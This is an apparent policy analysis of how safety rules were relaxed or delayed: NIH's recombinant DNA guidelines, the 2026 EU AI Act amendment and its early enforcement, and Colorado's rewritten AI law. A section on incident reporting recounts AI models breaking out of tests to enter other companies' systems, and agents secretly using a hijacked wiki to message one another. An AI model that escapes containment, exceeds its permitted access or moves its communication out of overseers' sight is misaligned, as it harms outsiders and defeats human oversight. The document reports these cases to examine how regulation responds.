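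Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested a more frightening possibility, that bacteria could carry a tumour virus into the body. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that also causes tumours in newborn hamsters. It suited the test because it infects mice very easily and a blood test can detect even infections without symptoms. Their team inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids in weakened K-12, then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. In other tests they injected only the DNA, or used a bacteria-infecting virus to carry it.

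The team published its main results in *Science* in 1979. Live bacteria with one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice, and neither did the purified plasmid. When the researchers cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid, it did cause infections, which showed that the DNA still worked and that the mice could catch the disease. But injecting the bacterial virus with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Some of the recombinant material also caused tumours in hamsters.

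EMBO ran its own polyoma experiment on mouse cells grown in the laboratory. None of the recombinant molecules was as infectious as ordinary polyoma DNA, and most were much less so.

The timing complicates the claim that evidence came before relaxation. NIH issued its first relaxed guidelines in December 1978, after the Falmouth and Ascot meetings, but the first polyoma results were not published until March 1979. EMBO's committee received its results in February 1980. The first relaxation therefore depended mainly on expert judgement and older research on K-12, and the polyoma tests could support only later relaxations. Opponents of the research had tried to stop the NIH experiment in a court case that lasted from May 1977 to March 1978.

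These experiments could not show what would happen if gut bacteria began making a hormone or toxin, or if engineered microbes spread through soil. They also used only one virus, polyoma, and tests with the intact virus could miss dangers created by small changes to its DNA. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reports that cutting the DNA in one region made it cause tumours in hamsters much more readily than the intact DNA did.

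Tests on a few hundred animals also cannot rule out rare events. If the true chance of infection is 1%, the chance that none of 300 mice is infected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no infections in 300 mice is therefore consistent with a risk of almost 1% per mouse. Researchers partly made up for this by giving the mice far more bacteria than a laboratory worker would swallow by accident.

### Relaxation in stages

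| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and exemptions for those judged least risky |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies; many researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more hosts and less notification |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempted |
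| April 1982 | Guidelines simplified, with more reductions in containment |

In April 1981 two scientists proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. One was David Baltimore, who had helped write the 1974 letter that began the pause. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised NIH on the guidelines, gave a version of this plan preliminary support. But in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for every institution with NIH funding. Some experiments still needed advance approval from NIH or a local committee.

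The obligation therefore survived, although it no longer applied to most experiments. NIH enforced it mainly by threatening to withdraw funding. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014), an American researcher carried out the first gene transfers into humans in Italy and Israel in 1980. He was later censured for misleading regulators and barred from NIH funding. Losing that funding was a severe penalty for a university scientist but would have meant little to a company that did not need NIH grants.

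### How confidently harm can be excluded

Talbot wrote that by 1983 researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. The years before 1979 are weak evidence for relaxation, because strict containment might have prevented accidents. The evidence is much better after 1981, because most work with K-12 was exempt by then and laboratories have since used the strain for decades without a known epidemic.

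That is good evidence against a dramatic danger from K-12, since doctors would probably have noticed clusters of a new infection. It is weaker evidence against a slightly higher risk of cancer among laboratory staff. In the 1980s, several researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris developed rare cancers. Later studies could not establish a link to genetic engineering, partly because the staff had also worked with radioactive materials and cancer-causing chemicals.

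The record of K-12 is also weak evidence about organisms that are already dangerous. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added one immune-system gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, while trying to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated mice. The virus does not infect people, but the experiment confirmed the Asilomar scientists' concern that genetic engineering could make a microbe deadlier by accident, even though they were probably wrong about K-12.

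In his 1991 essay, Fredrickson argued against judging the Asilomar decisions by the later absence of harm, because the participants could not have known about it. By the same reasoning, NIH's decisions to relax the guidelines in 1978 and 1981 were reasonable only if the evidence available at the time justified them.

### Scientists judging their own risks

Scientists had a personal interest in how the risks of genetic engineering experiments were judged, and those risks also fell on people who would gain nothing if the experiments succeeded. At a meeting in 1973, the Yale scientist Francis Black suggested that controlling cancer might be worth the loss of five or ten lives. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work. During the Asilomar conference, the campaign group Science for the People wrote that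 molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and asked for the research pause to continue until the public had a say.

*Molecular Politics* (1994), by the historian of science Susan Wright, makes the fullest case that politics shaped the risk assessment. According to a summary of her account in the environmental magazine Grist, scientists met to plan the polyoma tests and considered using bacteria known to cause disease. One speaker said this made more scientific sense but would take them in the wrong direction politically. Another said the issue was "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The scientists chose weakened bacteria, which were less likely to cause harm.

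That choice had a scientific reason, since researchers working with viral DNA were supposed to use weakened bacteria. But NIH later exempted ordinary K-12 as well, and the experiment could not fully support that decision. Rejecting a harder test because of how the result might look also left the possible transfer of DNA to more dangerous bacteria understudied.

The team published its hamster results in *Science* in September 1979, so Grist is wrong to claim that the disturbing tumour results never appeared in a major journal. The better criticism is that officials and newspapers presented mixed results as proof of safety.

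EMBO's motives were mixed too. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO planned its experiment both to identify real risks and to reduce restrictions on research. NIH had a similar conflict of interest because it promoted the research it supervised.

However, people with no stake in the field sometimes reached similar conclusions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The vote to keep the guidelines mandatory is also evidence against complete capture, although scientists had their own reason to want national rules. Fredrickson had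 feared that without them, local governments would set different rules.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In the 1980s the advisory committee also began reviewing gene therapy, in which doctors try to treat a disease by adding genes to a patient's cells. NIH proposed in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) to abolish the committee and give up its own power to approve experiments. It kept the committee after objections, but in 1997 left approval of gene therapy trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already reviewed them.

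Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a corrective gene carried by an altered cold virus. The virus had set off a massive immune reaction. The committee had reviewed and approved the trial in 1995, before it lost its power, so that loss is hard to blame for his death.

The FDA found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. NIH then checked other trials using the same type of virus and found that researchers had reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events on time. The main failure was therefore in enforcing duties that still applied.

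Gelsinger's death may be connected to the committee's decline in one way. The committee had wanted the researchers to inject the virus into an ordinary vein, but the FDA let them return to their original plan of using an artery leading to the liver. Nobody told the committee, which NIH was reorganising at the time. It is not clear that using a vein would have saved Gelsinger. His death also involved a different hazard from the one scientists had studied in the 1970s, since doctors deliberately gave him a large dose of virus. The case is a warning about supervision of medical trials, but very weak evidence against exempting K-12.

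### Why this relaxation was better founded

NIH separated experiments by risk, which most legislatures and agencies in the earlier cases did not do. It first exempted work that experts considered harmless and kept stricter rules for less familiar organisms. If a problem had appeared after the first step, NIH could have stopped before the next one.

The 1978 revision also made changes easier to challenge. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public health or the environment. Each local safety committee needed two members from outside the institution. But NIH also moved the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. This was reasonable for K-12, which scientists had studied closely, but harder to defend for organisms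 that nobody had tested.

The committee met regularly and could recommend tighter rules as well as looser ones. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH broadened the guidelines to cover gene therapy and the release of engineered organisms into the environment, while exempting some other experiments. A legislature that cuts a duty in a single amendment usually has no such committee to watch for new dangers.

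Because the guidelines were conditions of funding and not a statute, NIH could revise them about every three months without waiting for Congress. It could therefore correct mistakes while the technology was still young, which is when, according to Collingridge, technology is easiest to control. But a less careful agency could have removed useful protections just as quickly, and conditions tied to funding placed no binding duty on private companies.

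Scientists could also test part of the danger on mice in a sealed laboratory, an advantage that many regulators lack. Most importantly, NIH kept the 1976 guidelines in force during the tests. If the tests had shown that engineered bacteria easily spread a tumour virus, laboratories would already have been using the strictest containment available. When a legislature postpones a safety duty until it has better evidence, the public has no such protection if that evidence shows the technology is dangerous.

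## The EU AI Act: what the 2026 amendment changed and how enforcement began

Laboratories had worked under NIH's genetic engineering guidelines for more than two years when NIH relaxed them. The European Union changed its AI Act much earlier in the law's life. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties on many high-risk AI systems were due to apply. It postponed those duties but did not change those on the most capable models. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026, as scheduled in the original law.

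### Two sets of duties

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act for one of two reasons. The first is that its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan, or identifying people by their faces. The second is that it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under older EU laws.

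The developer of a high-risk system must look for risks and reduce them, use suitable training data, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Companies that use these systems also have duties. An employer, for example, must tell workers before using one on them. Most developers of systems on the list check their own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a certificate from a notified body.

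The other set of duties covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies often build products on. Under Article 53, their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

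Article 55 adds duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, 2026).

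The same technology can fall under both sets of obligations. If a company builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model, the tool is high-risk and the model's provider has separate duties under Article 53.

### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. They intended to finish before 2 August, when the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Two parliamentary committees approved the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

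The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows that governments adopted the amendment on 29 June. It is officially dated 8 July, the day the presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed it. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

Legislators had little choice but to pass the amendment faster than the original Act, which had taken more than three years, because companies had known since November that a postponement was likely and had good reason to stop preparing. If the vote had taken place after 2 August, the duties would have applied to firms that expected to have until late 2027. Proposing a postponement had made the original date harder to keep, much as the theory of time inconsistency predicts.

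### The new dates

| Rule | Date in the original Act | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" tools and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
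| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to penalise model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start a few months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than two fixed dates. Parliament and the governments made those two dates the only start dates. The duties could then no longer start early, but companies knew exactly when to be ready. The Commission also could not speed up or delay the duties by deciding when the standards were good enough.

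The postponement also widened the exemption for older systems, because the amendment moved the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the new application dates. The exemption covers later units of an unchanged design, so a company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling that design under the exemption for years.

Legislators could have kept the original cut-off, as they did in the deforestation law, and exempted only the systems that were on the market before August 2026. Developers would then have known that anything they launched during the delay would eventually have to comply. The Act does set a deadline for one group, high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

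### Narrower and weaker duties

Under the narrower definition of "safety component", software that stops lift doors from closing on somebody would still count, but software that sends the nearest lift to a waiting passenger usually would not, because people only wait longer if it fails.

This cut is smaller than it looks, because any AI whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts as a safety component, even if its purpose is efficiency. For instance, software that saves fuel in a gas boiler would qualify if a fault could make the boiler overheat. But the developer decides what a system is for and usually makes the first judgement about what could go wrong. A developer that sees its system only as a convenience feature may never check whether a failure could be dangerous.

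Of these cuts, only the one to AI literacy changed a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had been required to take measures to ensure, to the best of their ability, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The new, softer duty is therefore only modestly different in practice. The Commission had proposed replacing the duty on companies with a task for governments to encourage AI literacy, but Parliament and the Council kept part of the companies' duty.

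They also kept a second duty that the Commission had proposed to drop. If a developer decides that a system with a use on the high-risk list is not itself high-risk, for example because it only does a minor preparatory task, it must still register the system in an EU database. The amendment shortens the registration form. Without registration, outsiders could not see which developers had exempted themselves.

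The transfer of machinery to another law will work only if the Commission adds matching rules to that law on time. These are due by the day the AI Act's duties for other products begin. If the Commission is late, those duties will apply to AI in lifts before any equivalent rules apply to AI in factory robots.

More exceptions may follow the one for machinery. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases in which other product laws already give as much protection as the AI Act, and it may lift the matching AI Act duties in those cases. It can do this without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can object. The amendment forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but the Commission itself will judge whether protection would be reduced.

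The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission can now only publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the existing code, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025.

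The legislators argued that the power was unnecessary because a code has limited legal effect and does not give a presumption of compliance. They have a point. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, and those that refuse to sign must still meet the duties in another way. However, the Commission has lost a way to put pressure on developers that refuse.

### New bans and a stronger AI Office

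The amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the first ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

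The bans also cover systems not designed for these purposes, if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Developers must correct failures that users report and allow for attempts to get around the safeguards. For image generators, this is in effect a new safety duty, and it applies less than five months after the amendment entered into force. Legislators can evidently write a demanding rule quickly when the harm is visible and few people will defend the product.

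The other addition gives the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

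For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order it to keep data. It can make a company's promises legally binding, and it can make a company that breaks the rules pay for the investigation. A company that still refuses to comply risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

These powers cover AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the models underneath them. The articles on models let the Commission demand documents and access to a model, but do not provide for visits to a developer's offices. In practice the difference may be small when one company makes both the system and the model. But if a dangerous model is available only to the developer's own researchers, there may be no product to inspect.

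### Were the standards and authorities really missing?

The official reason for the delay was largely true. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations in 2023 to write the technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. By October 2026, two months after the duties would have applied, they had published only one. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

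Most governments were also late. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and a single contact point for each country. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Yicai that draws on a European Parliament briefing. If the duties had begun on time, many countries might have had nobody ready to check compliance.

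These failures were real, but that does not mean they justified everything done in response. The institutions that cited them, not companies, had caused them, and the people the Act was meant to protect bore the risk. The Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when the standards organisations are late. The legislators listed these specifications among the missing items, though the Commission could have started writing them as soon as the first deadline passed.

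A shortage of notified bodies was an even weaker reason for postponing the rules on hiring and credit, since developers assess those systems themselves. The shortage matters more for products, and the amendment included a practical remedy for them. Notified bodies that already check products under other EU laws can temporarily check the AI inside them too, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This requirement resembles the condition that got medical device manufacturers to apply early, but it binds the notified bodies rather than the developers.

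Developers of high-risk systems have no comparable deadline. They don't have to register, submit a risk assessment or show any progress before December 2027. Much of that work doesn't depend on the standards that a European committee is still writing. For example, a company can already test whether its hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

Late standards also can't explain why the legislators softened the literacy duty, changed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to another law. They cited the burden on smaller firms, unclear wording and overlapping rules. Some of these complaints may be fair, but more time would not have resolved them.

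The legislators asked the Commission to have the standards ready "in due time" but set no consequence for failing to do so. Only one standard had been published 14 months before the first new date, so a further request for delay is a real possibility. Companies that remember the 2026 delay will probably allow for another in their plans.

### Cosmetic change or gap in protection

The Council presented the amendment mainly as an economic measure, calling the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" in a statement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Industry got much of what it had asked for. The chief executives who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted a two-year pause, and developers of listed high-risk systems got 16 months. Machinery makers got the sector-specific law they preferred. But companies did not get a pause in the duties on models, and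 their complaints about the pace and complexity of the reform suggest that many were disappointed.

Raposo considers the changes cosmetic and is mostly right about the text of the high-risk duties. A developer of a hiring system will eventually have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, as the 2024 law required.

Trade unions described the delay as a gap in protection, and they have the better argument on timing. Under the original Act, an employer using AI to reject job applications in early 2027 would have had to ensure that a trained person oversaw the system. The amendment postpones that duty until December 2027, too late to help applicants rejected before then. Employers can also wait to tell their workers about high-risk systems. Privacy and discrimination law still give workers some protection, but the postponed record-keeping duties would have made it easier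 for someone who suspects discrimination to find evidence of it.

Rights groups such as European Digital Rights objected to the AI amendment because they saw it as part of a wider effort to weaken Europe's digital laws, since the Commission had proposed changes to privacy rules at the same time. They also feared that one delay would lead to others. The sustainability and deforestation laws give that fear some support, although the final AI amendment was in several respects milder than the Commission's proposal.

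Nobody has measured how much harm the gap will cause. Without those records, a lack of reported cases in 2027 would be weak evidence that the delay was safe.

### A year of duties without penalties

For models, by contrast, the amendment did not change the articles that define systemic risk, set out what developers must do, or let the Commission investigate and fine them. Developers of older models also kept their original 2027 deadline.

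There are several likely reasons. These duties had applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the amendment, and the major developers had already done some of the work. The code of practice gave them an accepted way to comply, so nobody could say technical guidance was missing. A single office in Brussels enforces the duties, so the slowness of national governments mostly did not matter. Most of the companies involved are American or Chinese, so a delay would have done less for European competitiveness. It is not possible to tell from the record which reason mattered most.

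However, the original Act had its own grace period. In the year before penalties began, the Commission also could not investigate developers or order corrections, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Legislators meant this to give companies time to adapt.

Some developers appear to have been slow to comply that year. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several large companies had published only vague descriptions of their training data. This disclosure duty concerns copyright more than safety, but it was one of the few duties where outsiders could check compliance.

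The AI Office also relied on developers' voluntary cooperation to examine their models. In spring 2026, after news about the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, replied that complying with information requests and, where necessary, giving access to models would become mandatory in August.

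### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over AI models took effect on 2 August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a series of steps. The AI Office first asks for information, and can fine a developer that does not answer or gives a misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, or the office's panel of scientific advisers warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including the source code. The Commission can then order changes, or restrict or withdraw the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

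The office has few people for this work. Virkkunen said in June that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A few days later, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people. These figures may cover different units or dates, so adding them together would not give a reliable total. By any count, a few dozen specialists supervise developers that can each assign far more people to a single model.

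The amendment gave the AI Office more work by making it responsible for many AI systems as well. Legislators wrote that the office must have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which means the money still has to come from the normal budget negotiations. The history of Dodd-Frank and of American bank supervisors suggests that a staff shortage can weaken a duty even when its text does not change.

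On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

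Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, argues in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests marked a clear change of approach. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative, whereas in the new letters the office assumed that developers had used the year to prepare. It expected them to know which category their models belonged to, to have their documents ready, and to have signed the code or found another way to comply. The office had also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

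By September the Commission was taking a sterner tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had not publicly used any of those stronger powers. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so the absence of fines is not yet evidence that the Commission is holding back.

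### The Hugging Face intrusion and incident reporting

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said some of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. These were the first prominent cases in which the EU could see whether Article 55's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" worked.

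Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The two accounts conflict about how the Commission learned of that incident, though Parliament may well have heard only when the public did. The public cannot check how quickly the companies reported, because neither they nor the Commission has published the notifications.

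The law may not have required OpenAI to file a report. Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap. If the duty doesn't cover unreleased models, OpenAI's notice was voluntary, and a less cooperative developer could lawfully have kept quiet. Yet an unreleased model that escapes from a test can still harm outsiders.

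Legislators created this gap in 2024, so the amendment did not cause it. They agreed on the amendment's text in May, two months before the incident. If negotiations had continued until after the incident, they might have extended the duty to unreleased models, just as they added the ban on nudification after the Grok scandal. The case is therefore a good argument for revising AI laws early, as long as the revision can also make them stricter.

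A second OpenAI incident exposed different weaknesses. The company's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

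The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable damage, so it is doubtful that either deadline applied. The regulator may most want to hear about events like this, in which a model does something nobody intended and, by luck, causes little harm. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and the 2017 American chemical rule would have required plants to investigate serious ones.

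By October the Commission wanted more than voluntary disclosures. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the two companies' documents insufficient and sent them formal requests about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

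Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Office can take this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and legal experts cited by Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* had similar doubts. By then Google had also reported an intrusion, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test. The Commission has one argument that holds even if the Act does not cover unreleased models. All three developers also sell models with systemic risk, and they must assess and reduce the risks of those models. If a released model is closely related to one that escaped, the incident is evidence about the released model too, and the AI Office can ask what the developer did with that evidence.

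## American AI laws rewritten before they took effect

The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk AI but kept most of them, while Colorado repealed a similar law before any company had to comply with it. The United States has no general law on AI, so states have written most of the rules. Colorado and New York both changed theirs a great deal between the first vote and the application date. Illinois has since adopted a duty that California and New York dropped, and the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

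### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 Act was the first broad American law on how private companies use AI. It covered software used to make automated decisions, such as ranking job applicants or setting insurance prices, and did not regulate frontier models. It therefore resembled the EU's rules on high-risk uses more than the EU's rules on models. From 1 February 2026, developers of such software and the companies using it would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination.

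When Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Companies had 20 months to prepare for a law that the governor had already said should change.

Colorado legislators could not agree on how to change the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session or in a special session that August, so they moved its start date to 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. Cost was one reason for the delay. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that state officials expected to spend $2.5 million to $6 million a year on the law. The amending bill was officially about measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but *SB 25B-004* (2025), by the state's analysts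 at Colorado Legislative Council Staff, summarises it as a five-month delay.

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). On 27 April the court blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce the Act, confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. In less than nine months, Colorado had delayed the Act, declined to enforce it, and repealed and replaced it.

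Unlike most American repeals, this one did not follow a change of power. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the original Act, the delay and the replacement, and Polis signed all three.

### Old and new duties compared

The table compares the signed texts, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
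|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and users of the software | Removed |
| Run a risk management programme | Users | Removed |
| Assess the software's impact | Users, every year and after major changes | Removed |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Give users documentation | Developers, including how they tested for discrimination | Developers, on intended uses, training data and known limits |
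| Tell people about the software before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Main reasons and the software's part in them | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not scores, opinions or predictions |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overturn the decision |
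| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | No fixed period | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The legislature mostly kept the duties owed to individuals and removed the duties to look for harm across all decisions. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30 of every 100 qualified men and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. Under the new law, each rejected woman can learn that software played a part in her case and ask a person to review the decision. But she cannot see the pattern, because only the employer or the developer has all the results, and the law no longer requires either to check them.

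Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado. The new law confirms that people can sue both developers and users of the software under existing anti-discrimination law, and it voids contract terms that would shift liability between them. A careful employer therefore still has a reason to test its software. But plaintiffs will find it harder to get evidence, because the impact assessments that might have contained it are no longer required.

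According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Mintz argues that the new law covers more kinds of technology than the 2024 Act and more decisions in which a person has the final say. The first point is right, since the new definition includes simpler software that the old one may have missed. The second is doubtful, because the 2024 Act covered software that assisted a decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome, while the new law applies only if the software's output actually affects the outcome.

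The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to enforce the law in the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. The duties apply for only six months of that year, and the department can assign other staff, but the amount is tiny for a law that covers employers, lenders, landlords and insurers across the state.

The legislature did at least require the attorney general to report, from January 2028, how many lawsuits the department has filed, how many companies it gave time to fix a violation, and how many of those failed to do so. But this requirement expires with the 60-day period on 1 January 2030, so it probably guarantees only two reports.

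### The request for another year

In October 2026, technology, banking and other business groups asked Attorney General Weiser for more time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest of them, wanted duties under his detailed rules to start at least 12 months after he publishes the final version. Those duties would then start at about the end of 2027, nearly two years after the original date.

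The groups' complaint was reasonable. The new law requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the same day companies must start to comply. If he takes until the deadline, companies will have no time to prepare after the rules are adopted. Legislators had argued about compliance dates for two years, then chose a timetable that was likely to produce another request for delay.

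Weiser instead promised that his department would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the Chamber that such a promise does not bind the attorney general and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. It also gives the public little to rely on, since a company that has done nothing by January can expect mild treatment, and probably 60 days to comply if the department writes to it.

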